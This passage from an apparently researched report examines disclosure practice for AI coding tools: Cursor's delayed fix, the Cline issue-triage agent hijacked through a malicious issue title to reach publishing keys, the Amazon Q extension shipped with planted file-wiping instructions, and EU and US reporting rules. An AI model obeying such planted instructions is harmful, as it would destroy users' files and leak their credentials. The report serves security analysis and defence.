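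Cursor also considered the practical risk small because the flaw affected only Windows, and only projects that already contained a malicious program with a specific name in a specific location. Customers who expected to handle hostile projects could turn on Workspace Trust, which opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode, and companies could enforce that setting on all their machines. Cursor accepted blame for its silence, saying it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner".

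The Stack's headline, *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*, is harsher than the statement quoted in the article. That statement describes a division of responsibility and a limit on bounties. Other companies divide responsibility similarly. GitHub tells researchers in its bounty programme that "cloning a repository means choosing to trust that code". No vendor could afford to pay a bounty for every harmful project that somebody uploads.

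In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard accepts shared responsibility in principle but argues that customers can be responsible only for decisions the software shows them. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day to review a change or investigate a bug, and they expect to read the files, not run them. Mindgard points out that Workspace Trust was off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Cursor hadn't shown that the recommended restricted mode stopped this attack, which took place while the project was loading, and Mindgard hadn't tested it.

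Mindgard has the better argument. When Anthropic rejected GhostApproval, it could say that the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit. A Cursor user with the default settings had approved nothing beyond opening the folder. The narrow preconditions reduce the number of possible victims, but they don't make the attack harder, because the attacker writes the project and can put the program where it needs to be. Anthropic took 19 days to fix CVE-2025-59536, which also let a project run commands before the developer had agreed to anything.

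According to The Hacker News, Cymulate had reported the same kind of flaw in several tools besides Cursor, and none of their makers had shipped a fix by 4 June. OpenAI closed the report about its Codex desktop app as not applicable. Google agreed that the finding in Gemini CLI was valid. GitHub paid a bounty for the one in Copilot CLI, then downgraded it to low severity. Older precedents support Mindgard's position. In 2020, a similar mistake in a widely used program for storing developers' passwords received a CVE number and a fix.

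### When did Cursor fix it?

VulnCheck, rather than Cursor, assigned the CVE number, and did so quickly. *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE* (VulnCheck, 2026), the record for CVE-2026-63093, dates its reservation to 15 July and its publication to 17 July. Because VulnCheck was willing to assign a number, nobody had to ask a Root to order one. VulnCheck rated the remote code execution (RCE) flaw 8.7 out of 10. CISA's assessment on 17 July listed a proof of concept but no known exploitation.

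The record was less helpful about which versions were affected. As updated on 28 July, its product identifier matches only 3.2.16, so a scanner that relies on the identifier would miss every other release. But the record also marks unlisted versions as affected by default, which would include any fixed version. VulnCheck's own advisory gives a third range, 3.2.16 and earlier. Such discrepancies can arise when a CNA has to base a record on a researcher's last test, without the vendor's knowledge of when the flaw was introduced and fixed.

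The date of the fix is harder to establish. In press reports, a Cursor spokesperson said the company had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also reported a silent fix just before publication. But Cursor's forum post of 15 July named no fixed version and offered Workspace Trust as the remedy.

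A customer asked about this in a forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*. The customer's security team had paused use of Cursor because it couldn't find a vendor statement that the flaw was fixed, and it wouldn't accept news articles as a substitute. A Cursor employee replied with a link to the July post. The customer then asked whether the code had changed, since the customer's own test of a recent build suggested that the attack no longer worked even with Workspace Trust off.

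In August Cursor updated its July post to say that it had changed the faulty code and to tell users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor confirmed this in the customer's thread and promised to work on how it communicates such issues. Version details in an unrelated bug report, *Windows: Desktop shortcut breaks after auto update*, show that Cursor built 3.13.25 on 28 July, two weeks after Mindgard's publication.

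Perhaps engineers changed the code on 13 July and the change reached users later, or perhaps an early repair was incomplete. Cursor's statements don't make clear which happened, so 3.13.25 is the first version that users can safely treat as fixed. If an earlier release contained a working fix, Cursor's post of 15 July left out the most useful advice for its customers, which was to update.

The Hacker News checked all 33 of Cursor's published advisories on 15 July and found none about this flaw. The August update, an edit to an old forum post, comes closest to a bulletin. It includes the fixed version and what users should install, but omits the CVE number, the range of affected versions and any advice to check whether a project had already used the flaw. People who subscribe to Cursor's advisories wouldn't necessarily see the edit.

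### What a deadline does

A disclosure deadline is a date on which the finder will publish even if the vendor has no fix. Without one, the vendor decides how long users stay uninformed, which could be indefinitely if it never answers. A deadline also gives the vendor's engineers an argument for fixing the flaw now. If the finder uses the same period for every vendor, nobody has to negotiate each case or wonder whether the finder is bluffing.

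The other reason is that secrecy protects users less over time, because someone else may find the same flaw and not report it. Cymulate reported the same kind of mistake in Cursor's command-line tool while Mindgard was still waiting, so at least two teams had been looking in the right area.

However, publishing a flaw before it is fixed gives attackers a method they might never have found. The harm is greatest when the flaw is easy to exploit and slow to fix, because many people can copy the attack before users can install a patch. Users who don't read security news face the added risk without seeing the warning. A rigid deadline can also be unfair to a vendor making honest progress on a difficult fix, which is why most policies allow some exceptions.

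CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor ships a fix within that time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before releasing details, so that users can update. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw.

| Policy | Counting from the first email, 15 December | Counting from HackerOne's confirmation, 20 January |
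|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, 45 days | 29 January | 6 March |
| Project Zero, 90 days | 15 March | 20 April |
| Mindgard's actual wait | 14 July, 211 days | 14 July, 175 days |

The later starting date is fairer to Cursor, whose invitation system had failed. Even counting from then, Mindgard waited almost twice as long as Project Zero would have, so it's hard to call the disclosure hasty.

A better complaint is that Mindgard doesn't seem to have set a publication date. Its timeline doesn't mention publication until a notice to HackerOne on 1 June, two months after its last request for news. A deadline announced in January would have warned Cursor that ignoring the report would lead to publication. If Cursor had still ignored it, users would have learned of the flaw in April. Mindgard waited longer than the usual policies require, but the wait put less pressure on Cursor than a deadline would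 have.

Mindgard calls full disclosure "the nuclear option" and argues that withholding the details no longer served users. It also had a commercial interest in the attention, since it is an AI security company and its first post recommends security testing for AI systems. Within three days of publication, Cursor had issued a statement and the flaw had a CVE number, after months in which Mindgard's requests had produced neither. But attackers also had a simple, complete method for exploiting the flaw at least two weeks before the first version that Cursor has publicly vouched for.

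Mindgard could have warned the public before it released the method. Project Zero began a trial of a similar approach in July 2025, announcing the affected product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details. Attackers can use such a notice to decide where to look, and some might have found a flaw as simple as Cursor's. But finding it would have taken more work than copying a published demonstration, and users would have had some time to take precautions before the method was public.

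### Pay, fix, warn

Cursor had to make three decisions about Mindgard's report. For six months, the result for its users was the same as if the scope ruling had settled all three.

Vendors can decide which reports to pay for, and Mindgard agrees that they may set these limits. Cursor can reasonably exclude attacks that start from a malicious project if it would otherwise receive thousands of reports about them. The decision affects the researcher's income and perhaps the kinds of flaw that researchers look for, but not how dangerous the flaw is.

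Whether to fix a flaw is an engineering decision that depends on how much harm the flaw could do, how much work a repair would take, and what the repair might break. Here the potential harm was large, and Mindgard used earlier cases in other developer tools to show that the accepted repair was well known. Cursor eventually made that repair but did not withdraw its scope ruling, which appears directly above the announcement of the fix in the same forum post.

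Cursor had also handled the fix and the report separately in another case. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reports that Cursor fixed a different flaw within three days and then closed the report as informative. GitHub, by contrast, paid a bounty for a Copilot CLI report but had not fixed the flaw by early June.

Whether to warn users depends on whether they could act on the information. The shared responsibility model gives Cursor a reason to warn them, because customers who are responsible for deciding which projects are safe to open need to know that opening one can run a program. The more risk a vendor leaves with its customers, the stronger its reason to tell them about it, even if it doesn't plan to change the product. The CVE rules' advice on when to publish also supports warning them.

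### What users could have done in January

A two-sentence warning would have been enough, without explaining how the flaw works. It needed to state only that opening an untrusted project in Cursor on Windows can run code from that project, and that users should open such projects only on an isolated machine until there is a fix.

An individual developer could then have opened unfamiliar projects in Windows Sandbox or another disposable environment, as Mindgard recommended in July, or read them in a different editor first. Companies had stronger options. Windows lets administrators block programs from running inside developers' project folders. That rule works without knowing the malicious file's name, though it would also stop some legitimate programs that developers build there. A company could also have kept cloud keys off the machines its staff used to review outside code, or paused Cursor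 on Windows, as the customer in the forum thread did after the publicity.

All of these precautions take time, and plenty of developers would have ignored them. Open-source maintainers, security reviewers and others who handle strangers' code for a living had the most reason to follow them. HackerOne had reproduced the flaw by 16 January, so Cursor could have warned them almost six months before Mindgard did.

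## Compromises and near misses at Cline, Amazon Q and Flowise

In January 2026, while Mindgard waited for a reply from Cursor, the security researcher Adnan Khan was waiting for one from Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. Somebody stole Cline's publishing keys before the company replied to Khan. In two other incidents, Amazon Q users escaped damage from a hijacked release in July 2025, and users of the application builder Flowise had months of warning before attacks began.

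### Thirty-nine days without an answer

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an AI agent to its GitHub project to sort incoming issues. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Code Action, started whenever anyone opened an issue, and could run commands. Its prompt included the issue's title, so a stranger could take it over in much the same way as the agents in Guan's research. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explained how the attack could spread from there to Cline's releases.

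The sorting job held little worth stealing, but it shared a store of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could plant files there for the nightly job to pick up. The nightly job held keys for two extension marketplaces and for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line tool. The same keys could publish ordinary releases, so an attacker who stole them could have sent malicious code to the many users who install updates automatically.

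| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer |
| 18 January | Khan messages Cline's chief executive on X |
| 28 January | An unknown attacker opens an issue with a malicious title |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
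| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they have working Cline keys |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all the keys |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes an unauthorised version of the command-line tool |

The entry for 28 January comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The attacker copied the technique from a test copy of Cline's project that Khan had left public. Khan also noticed nightly jobs failing between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested tampering. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably hunting for bug bounties, since the same account had just probed a test project at another company. Nobody has publicly identified the person who later used the stolen key.

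The attack came 12 days before Khan's article, so the article didn't give the attacker the idea. The public test copy probably did, and Khan could have avoided that by keeping it private. Still, Cline had had the report for 27 days by then, and the fix took half an hour once it started. Another security company had already publicly described the same kind of mistake, so an attacker might have found it without Khan's help.

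A stricter disclosure deadline would hardly have helped, because CERT/CC's usual 45 days would have run until 15 February, well after the attack. Cline needed someone to read its security mailbox. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline acknowledged that it hadn't dealt with the report until Khan published, and promised a formal process with set response times.

### A clean audit and a live key

Cline tried to replace its keys on 9 February, but staff deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. The npm management page they checked showed no active keys, but it didn't list the exposed one. When Khan passed on the anonymous emailer's warning, Cline replied that it had audited every release since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. It added, "No action is required by Cline users."

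The audit seems to have been accurate, but it couldn't support that advice because the thief hadn't published an unauthorised release yet. Six days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used the key to publish version 2.3.0. It matched the previous version except that installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

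In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, Likhith (2026) counts about 4,000 downloads in that time. Fewer machines may have been affected, since a build server can download the same package many times. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release after 14 minutes, partly because an ordinary user account had published it instead of Cline's automated build. The release still remained available for most of the next eight hours.

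On 9 February, Khan had advised users to stay on a version of the command-line tool they knew to be good. Anyone who followed that advice avoided 2.3.0. Cline could have given all its users the same advice until it had confirmed that the old keys no longer worked, a check it now requires.

### How the databases recorded 2.3.0

Cline published an advisory the same day. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists a severity of "low" and no CVE number. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026) also lists no CVE number, but it classifies the release as malicious. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a separate database of malicious packages, does too. Cline maintains that it delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program.

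Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install on someone's machine without asking, because it is designed to run in the background with access to the terminal and the whole disk. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but that is less relevant because 2.3.0 installed the latest version. Bargury also objected to the low rating.

The rating is defensible for what 2.3.0 did, but it is a poor guide to how exposed Cline's users had been, since the thief could have used the same key to send them a program that stole passwords. The advisory mentions a compromised key but not how the thief got it. A security team would have to read the post-mortem to learn that, for 50 days, anyone with a GitHub account could have tried to steal Cline's publishing keys.

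### Instructions that failed to run

On 13 July 2025, an intruder added instructions to the public code of Amazon Q's VS Code extension that told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS shipped the instructions in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) put the extension's total installs at more than 964,000, though only some of those users would have received 1.84.0.

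The intruder got in through CodeBuild, an AWS service that builds and tests software. According to a separate bulletin from AWS (2025), CodeBuild automatically tested changes outsiders proposed, and it had access to a key that could be used to change the project. The intruder submitted a change that extracted the key. The same method had also exposed the key for another AWS project, a toolkit for .NET developers.

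AWS found the change quickly. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the clean version, 1.85.0, to 19 July from GitHub timestamps, about 31 hours after the release of 1.84.0. AWS withdrew 1.84.0 from the marketplace by 23 July, but hasn't given the exact date. The newsletter Last Week in AWS complained that AWS did this without a changelog note, an advisory or a CVE number.

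404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* made the incident public on the morning of 23 July. A person claiming responsibility said they had deliberately made the instructions defective to see whether AWS would admit what had happened. The claim is hard to verify, and Zenity Labs found no trace of the June code submission the person described. AWS published its first bulletin about 11 hours after the article.

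### Four accounts in a week

The first version of AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) gave readers little reason to worry, and AWS then revised the bulletin at least twice. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) preserves an intermediate version and dates the bulletin to 19 July, although AWS's own page gives 23 July. The CVE record followed, and NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025) reproduces it.

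| Date | AWS's account of the code |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Someone had attempted an unapproved change, which "did not affect any production services or end-users" |
| By 25 July | AWS had found the change through further investigation, and bad formatting would have stopped it from working |
| 25 July, evening | AWS had distributed malicious code with the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from executing |
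| 30 July | The code runs when the extension starts, but fails when it tries to call Amazon Q's command-line tool |

AWS also changed its advice. A spokesperson had described installing 1.85.0 as "an added precaution", but by the evening of 25 July AWS was telling customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0.

AWS maintained throughout that the code had harmed no customers. Last Week in AWS questioned how AWS could know, because the instructions told the agent to record its deletions only on the user's own machine. But AWS could tell from the code alone, provided it read the code correctly, because a syntax error of this kind would make the call fail on every machine. Wiz's *CodeBreach* supports AWS's claim, but also confirms that the code ran on users' machines before it failed. The first bulletin was therefore wrong to say that the issue hadn't affected users.

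### What users needed to know anyway

Incidents like this are near misses, in which an attack gets past some defences but causes no known damage. AWS's customers still had to act, because installed copies of 1.84.0 remained on their machines after AWS withdrew it. In its final bulletin, AWS included a digital fingerprint for finding those copies and asked people with forks of the extension to update them too.

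Companies also needed to know that an intruder had been able to change Amazon Q's code. Reading the defective code was enough to show that it did nothing, but the intruder could have made other changes. A cautious company might have wanted to stop using the extension until AWS had checked the rest of the code.

The CodeBuild bulletin of 25 July was probably the most useful document for other software makers, because their projects could have the same weakness. An attacker could have been exploiting it in any of them, whether or not the instructions in Amazon Q worked. AWS advised software makers to stop building outsiders' changes automatically, search their project logs for unusual use of CodeBuild's keys, and replace keys that could alter code.

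The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* argued that an earlier advisory would have let customers check their computers immediately, and reported that AWS hadn't explained the delay. AWS may have wanted to finish its investigation first, and the errors in its first bulletin suggest it hadn't finished. It also had a good reason not to describe the CodeBuild method before protections were ready. But on 19 July AWS could have told customers to remove version 1.84.0 and promised details later, without revealing how the intruder got in.

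### What Wiz found next

Publicity about Amazon Q led Wiz's researchers to examine how other projects used CodeBuild. They found four AWS projects with a filter that was supposed to let only trusted people start builds, but two missing characters in the filter allowed other people to start them too.

One of the four was AWS's toolkit for JavaScript developers, which Wiz found in 66% of cloud environments and which AWS's own web console uses. Wiz gained full control of that project. AWS had added a protection against extracting keys from CodeBuild after the Amazon Q incident, but had overlooked one running program, and Wiz took the key from that program.

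Wiz reported its findings on 25 August 2025, and AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours. AWS then searched its logs and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. In January 2026 it published a bulletin, *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), although no customer had suffered harm or needed to act. Other companies that use such filters could then check their own.

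Wiz says in its report that it began examining CodeBuild because of the Amazon Q incident, though it might have done so eventually anyway. If AWS had stayed silent about the incident, as it did between 19 and 23 July, Wiz would have had no incident to follow up.

### Flowise had six months' notice

Flowise's customers got an early warning about CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in a component that lets people enter settings for an MCP server. Flowise ran those settings as program code, so an attacker could take control of the server. This flaw is different from the ones OX Security found in Flowise's list of permitted commands.

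Kim SooHyun reported the flaw, and Flowise fixed it in version 3.0.6 in September 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) dates the public record to 22 September and lists the severity as 10 out of 10.

The first known attacks came the following spring. SecurityWeek reported that VulnCheck had seen attempts to exploit the flaw, and GCVE lists exploitation as confirmed on 10 April 2026, 200 days after the record was published. The newsletter threatroad, in *Your AI Agent Has More Access Than Your Employees*, reported that the attempts came from a single IP address and that more than 12,000 Flowise servers were reachable online.

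That figure counts reachable servers, some of which may have had the update. GCVE's source gave only 70% confidence that exploitation had succeeded. The public evidence shows that someone was attacking Flowise servers half a year after the fix, but not how many servers were still vulnerable or how many the attacker took over.

Flaws in the notices may have slowed some updates. The CVE record lists only version 3.0.5 as affected, whereas SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* gives a range that starts at version 2.2.7. A scanner that looked only for 3.0.5 would have missed a server running 3.0.4. According to Flowise's advisory, an attacker needs a login key, but SonicWall says no login is required. A company that had kept its keys private might have relied on Flowise's advisory and put off the update.

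Better notices could fix those problems, but they would do less for a company that had forgotten it was running Flowise, or one that knew about the flaw but feared an update would break its applications.

Publishing the record gave attentive owners a way to protect themselves. Attackers could also read it during the same 200 days, but nobody reported an attack for most of that period.

### What an earlier notice could have prevented

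Cline could have prevented the theft of its keys without a public notice. A public warning in January, while the agent was still running, might have made things worse, since anyone could open an issue. A warning to users would have been useful from 9 February, when Cline had removed the agent but couldn't be sure its keys were safe. It could have protected some of the people who downloaded version 2.3.0 eight days later.

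If the malicious code in Amazon Q 1.84.0 had worked, it could have started deleting files as soon as the extension opened, so a notice on 19 July would have come too late for anyone who had already installed that version. Earlier notice would still have helped customers remove the remaining copies and look for other changes.

Likhith also recommends waiting two days before installing any new version of a package. A similar delay for editor extensions would have avoided both hijacked releases, since Cline replaced 2.3.0 after eight hours and AWS replaced 1.84.0 after 31 hours. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, unless a bulletin lists the updates to install immediately.

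### If only completed compromises were public

The public record would be much thinner if vendors and researchers published only attacks that had reached their goal.

| Incident | First public warning | With completed compromises only |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | Khan's article, 9 February 2026 | The advisory for 2.3.0, 17 February 2026 |
| Amazon Q | 404 Media's article and AWS's bulletin, 23 July 2025 | No notice to customers |
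| CodeBuild filters | Wiz's report and AWS's bulletin, 15 January 2026 | No notice |
| Flowise | CVE record, 22 September 2025 | April 2026 at the earliest |

Even the Cline entry might have come later or not at all without Khan's article, which prompted Cline to remove the agent and start replacing its keys. Otherwise, the thief could also have kept valid keys for the extension marketplaces, and the agent would have stayed open to other attackers.

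It can also be unclear whether a compromise is complete. The intruder at Amazon stole a key and changed AWS's code, so the attack on AWS succeeded even though the attack on its customers failed. At Cline, the thief had the keys by 9 February, but the company's audit two days later found nothing wrong. A vendor that waits for a completed compromise has to decide whose compromise counts, and it may not know that one has happened.

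CVE numbers are not a reliable way to count attacks on coding tools. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* let each CNA decide whether a product that somebody has modified to be malicious counts as a vulnerability. AWS assigned a CVE number to Amazon Q's hijacked release, although the malicious code in it failed. Cline's release, which installed software that its users hadn't asked for, has no CVE number.

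## Rules that wait for evidence of exploitation

Two official schemes apply once there is evidence of an attack, even if the attack did not succeed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires companies to report flaws that attackers are using, and the US government keeps a catalogue of such flaws to help decide which ones agencies should fix first. Neither forbids vendors from publishing earlier.

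### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The CRA is a product-safety law that covers most software and hardware able to connect to a device or network. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal site, defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one with "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that becomes aware of one in its product has had to report it in stages:

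1. An early warning within 24 hours.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours, with the general nature of the flaw and any steps users can take.
3. A final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

The manufacturer files these reports through a single online platform. They go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The CSIRT can delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, such as during a coordinated disclosure.

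The reports are confidential, so the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to warning the public. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is slow, the CSIRT may inform users itself.

A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger any of these duties. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission says, for example, that a vendor doesn't have to report a flaw that ethical hackers submit through a bug bounty if nobody has evidence of malicious use, even when no fix exists. Under this rule, Cursor could have left Mindgard's report unanswered for seven months without having to notify the authorities.

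The Act is stricter about attacks on the vendor itself. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents within 24 hours and again within 72 hours, with a final report due a month after the 72-hour notification. An incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code in the product or on a user's system, whether or not it does. The Act gives the example of an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel for security updates. Amazon Q's hijacked release would fit well, although the malicious code in it failed. The theft of Cline's publishing keys would probably fit too, even before the thief published anything. Both happened before the reporting duty began, and the Commission doesn't ask for reports on anything a company already knew about by then.

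Coding tools also contain other people's libraries. If attackers exploit a library flaw through a product, both the product's maker and the library's maker must report it, according to the Commission. Under the CVE rules, however, only the library gets a CVE number for the flaw. If attackers had exploited the empty-allowlist flaw after September 2026, Anthropic would have had to report it for Claude Code, even though the product never received its own CVE number.

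The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software that they only access remotely. Claude Code on a laptop is therefore covered, while a hosted tool such as Kiro Web may not be. The distinction is less clear for coding agents because the program on the laptop needs a model that runs on remote servers. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it.

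### A later duty to publish fixed flaws

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, once a manufacturer has released a security update, it must publish information about the flaws the update fixes, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The information must cover which product is affected, how severe each flaw is, what it could do and how to remedy it. The update must also come with an advisory message that includes any action users should take.

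*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) observes that silent patching falls outside the Act's mandatory notifications. That is true of the reports to authorities, but the duty to publish directly covers silent fixes, including those for flaws that a vendor finds itself. Anthropic's second sandbox repair and Cursor's browser repair would both be hard to defend under that duty.

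A manufacturer may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the fix. That would cover the days between a release and a bulletin. It is less clear whether a vendor could also wait for competitors to fix the same flaw. Anthropic might have wanted to do so in June 2026, when it released its fix for plugin pinning before anyone else.

The duty to announce a fixed flaw begins only when an update exists, so a vendor that rejects a report, or responds by editing its documentation, has nothing to announce. The Act does define a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities without delay. Manufacturers must also tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. Developers open strangers' projects every day,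 so Cursor might have had to mention the danger in its instructions. But the Act doesn't require a CVE number, which would let scanners flag the flaw.

Products on the market before December 2027 are exempt from these handling duties, but their manufacturers must still report exploited flaws. A coding tool that changes substantially in later releases would probably lose the exemption.

### What the American catalogue requires

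CISA maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry:

1. The flaw has a CVE identifier.
2. There is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in the wild.
3. There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

Evidence of exploitation doesn't have to include a victim. CISA counts failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. It doesn't count scanning, security research or a proof of concept.

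The European rule is less clear about failed attempts. The Commission lists a manufacturer's own honeypot as one possible way to learn of exploitation, but the Act's introductory text describes a security breach that has affected users or other people.

| Evidence | Report required under the CRA | Entry possible in CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's demonstration | No | No |
| An attack on a decoy | Possibly | Yes |
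| A failed attack on a real company | Unclear | Yes |
| A successful attack on a real company | Yes, once the manufacturer is aware | Yes |

For coding tools, the CVE condition is the biggest obstacle. If criminals began stealing keys through Claude Code Security Review, CISA couldn't list the flaw until somebody assigned it a CVE number. The CVE Program's appeal process could produce one within about a week, but agencies wouldn't find the flaw in the catalogue until then. A list of exploited flaws therefore works best when CNAs have already numbered them, which the CVE definition lets them do before any attack.

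The lack of a complete fix for prompt injection is less of a problem, because CISA accepts removing a product from the network as a remedy when it can't be updated.

Whether a flaw is in the catalogue also matters less than it used to. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that makes catalogue status one of four factors that determine how quickly federal agencies must repair a flaw. According to ExecutiveGov, the other three are whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. An unexploited flaw can now be given high priority because of these other factors.

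Public exposure is a poor criterion for coding agents, however. A developer's laptop usually accepts no connections from the internet, so an agency would probably class it as unexposed, even though the agent on it may read web pages and bug reports from strangers all day.

### Who pays for the evidence

A vendor that warns users only after an attack has succeeded relies on its first victims to discover the danger. They lose their keys or source code, and only later users benefit from the warning. This would be easier to accept if the vendor had no other way of knowing, but in most of the cases described so far, a researcher had already sent it a working demonstration.

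Victims may also not know they were attacked, as the demonstrations by Check Point and Guan showed. An agent's log may not reveal the theft, because the file read and the web request it records may both look like part of the job. Unless somebody connects the two, the theft goes unnoticed until an unrelated investigation finds the stolen key months later, if one ever does.

A vendor that doesn't look for attacks will find even less evidence of exploitation. The Commission says manufacturers can learn of exploitation through customer complaints, threat reports and their own monitoring, but that the reporting duty doesn't require them to watch any of these channels. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the Commission's guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A manufacturer that does little monitoring may rarely reach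 that point.

Ruohonen and Timmers ask whose evidence of exploitation counts, and warn that exploited flaws may go unreported if vendors alone decide. But they note that public authorities have their own monitoring systems, so a vendor that stayed quiet could later be found to have broken the law. Under the Act, if a researcher or customer tells a CSIRT about an exploited flaw, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay, and the manufacturer would then find it hard to claim it didn't know.

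From December 2027 the Act will also require products to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, where their risk assessment calls for it. Better records would make attacks on coding agents easier to find, but only after the attacks had happened.

### An attack that works one time in a hundred

Coding agents make the problem worse because an attack on them may work only occasionally. For example, a planted instruction might take over a hypothetical agent in 1% of attempts.

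If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, a triager who tries it ten times has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of seeing it work at least once, and may well close the report after ten failures. An attacker who tries it 500 times has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of succeeding at least once and can expect about five successes.

The triager would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work. Ten failures don't rule out a much more reliable attack either, because one that worked a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

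An attacker can also plant the same text in 500 projects with little more work than planting it in one, and when an agent ignores the text, usually nobody notices. If only one victim in ten noticed and told the vendor, the vendor would on average first hear of the attack from the tenth victim.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, with the same 1% chance each time, but real attempts often aren't. An attack might work every time on 1% of setups and never on the rest. A triager with one randomly chosen setup would then have a 1% chance of seeing it work, no matter how often they repeated the test, while an attacker who reached 500 different setups would still have a 99% chance of finding a vulnerable one. The experiments by Isbarov and colleagues on GitHub workflows are closer to this case, since each attack gave the same result in all five runs. A triager may therefore learn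 more from trying an attack on several setups than from repeating it on one.

Attackers also learn from failure and change their wording, which tends to raise their chances of success. A vendor that spots the early attempts can lower those chances. Attackers will get more tries than the vendor unless the vendor automates its testing, and that difference matters more than the exact figures.

### The case for a threshold

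Vendors have good reasons to want more than a plausible description of a flaw. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, participants described report volumes rising by ten times or more, which they attributed to AI tools. Many of the reports were duplicates or ordinary bugs presented as security flaws. Some contained made-up evidence or referred to files and functions that didn't exist in the project. Participants also said that obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, which means that staff have to read further before they can tell that a report is wrong. They described backlogs, burnout and worse relations with researchers.

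These comments came from people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated their polling as a trial run, so "ten times" isn't an industry average. A minority of attendees had seen no meaningful change. The growth of the CVE catalogue is better documented. It gained about 130 records a day in 2025. No security team can treat that many notices as urgent, and people who receive too many alerts start to ignore the important ones.

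Evidence of exploitation is a sensible way to decide which flaws to fix first. Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence told the forum that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers used. A team with time to fix five flaws this week should probably start with the ones attackers are using.

Early publication can also help attackers. CISA acknowledges that a public proof of concept makes exploitation more likely, and warns that AI may shorten the time between a fix's release and the first attacks on people who haven't installed it. At Cline, the intruder copied a technique from a researcher's public test project. A vendor whose fix is almost ready has a strong case for asking the researcher to wait.

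These arguments help decide which flaws to handle first, how much detail to publish and when, but they don't justify telling users nothing until an attack succeeds. A vendor can publish a short notice without the attack method and state that it knows of no attacks. A security team can then give the notice low priority, or high priority if its developers work on strangers' code. A silent fix also doesn't hide the flaw from attackers who compare the old version with the new one, and AI makes that comparison easier.

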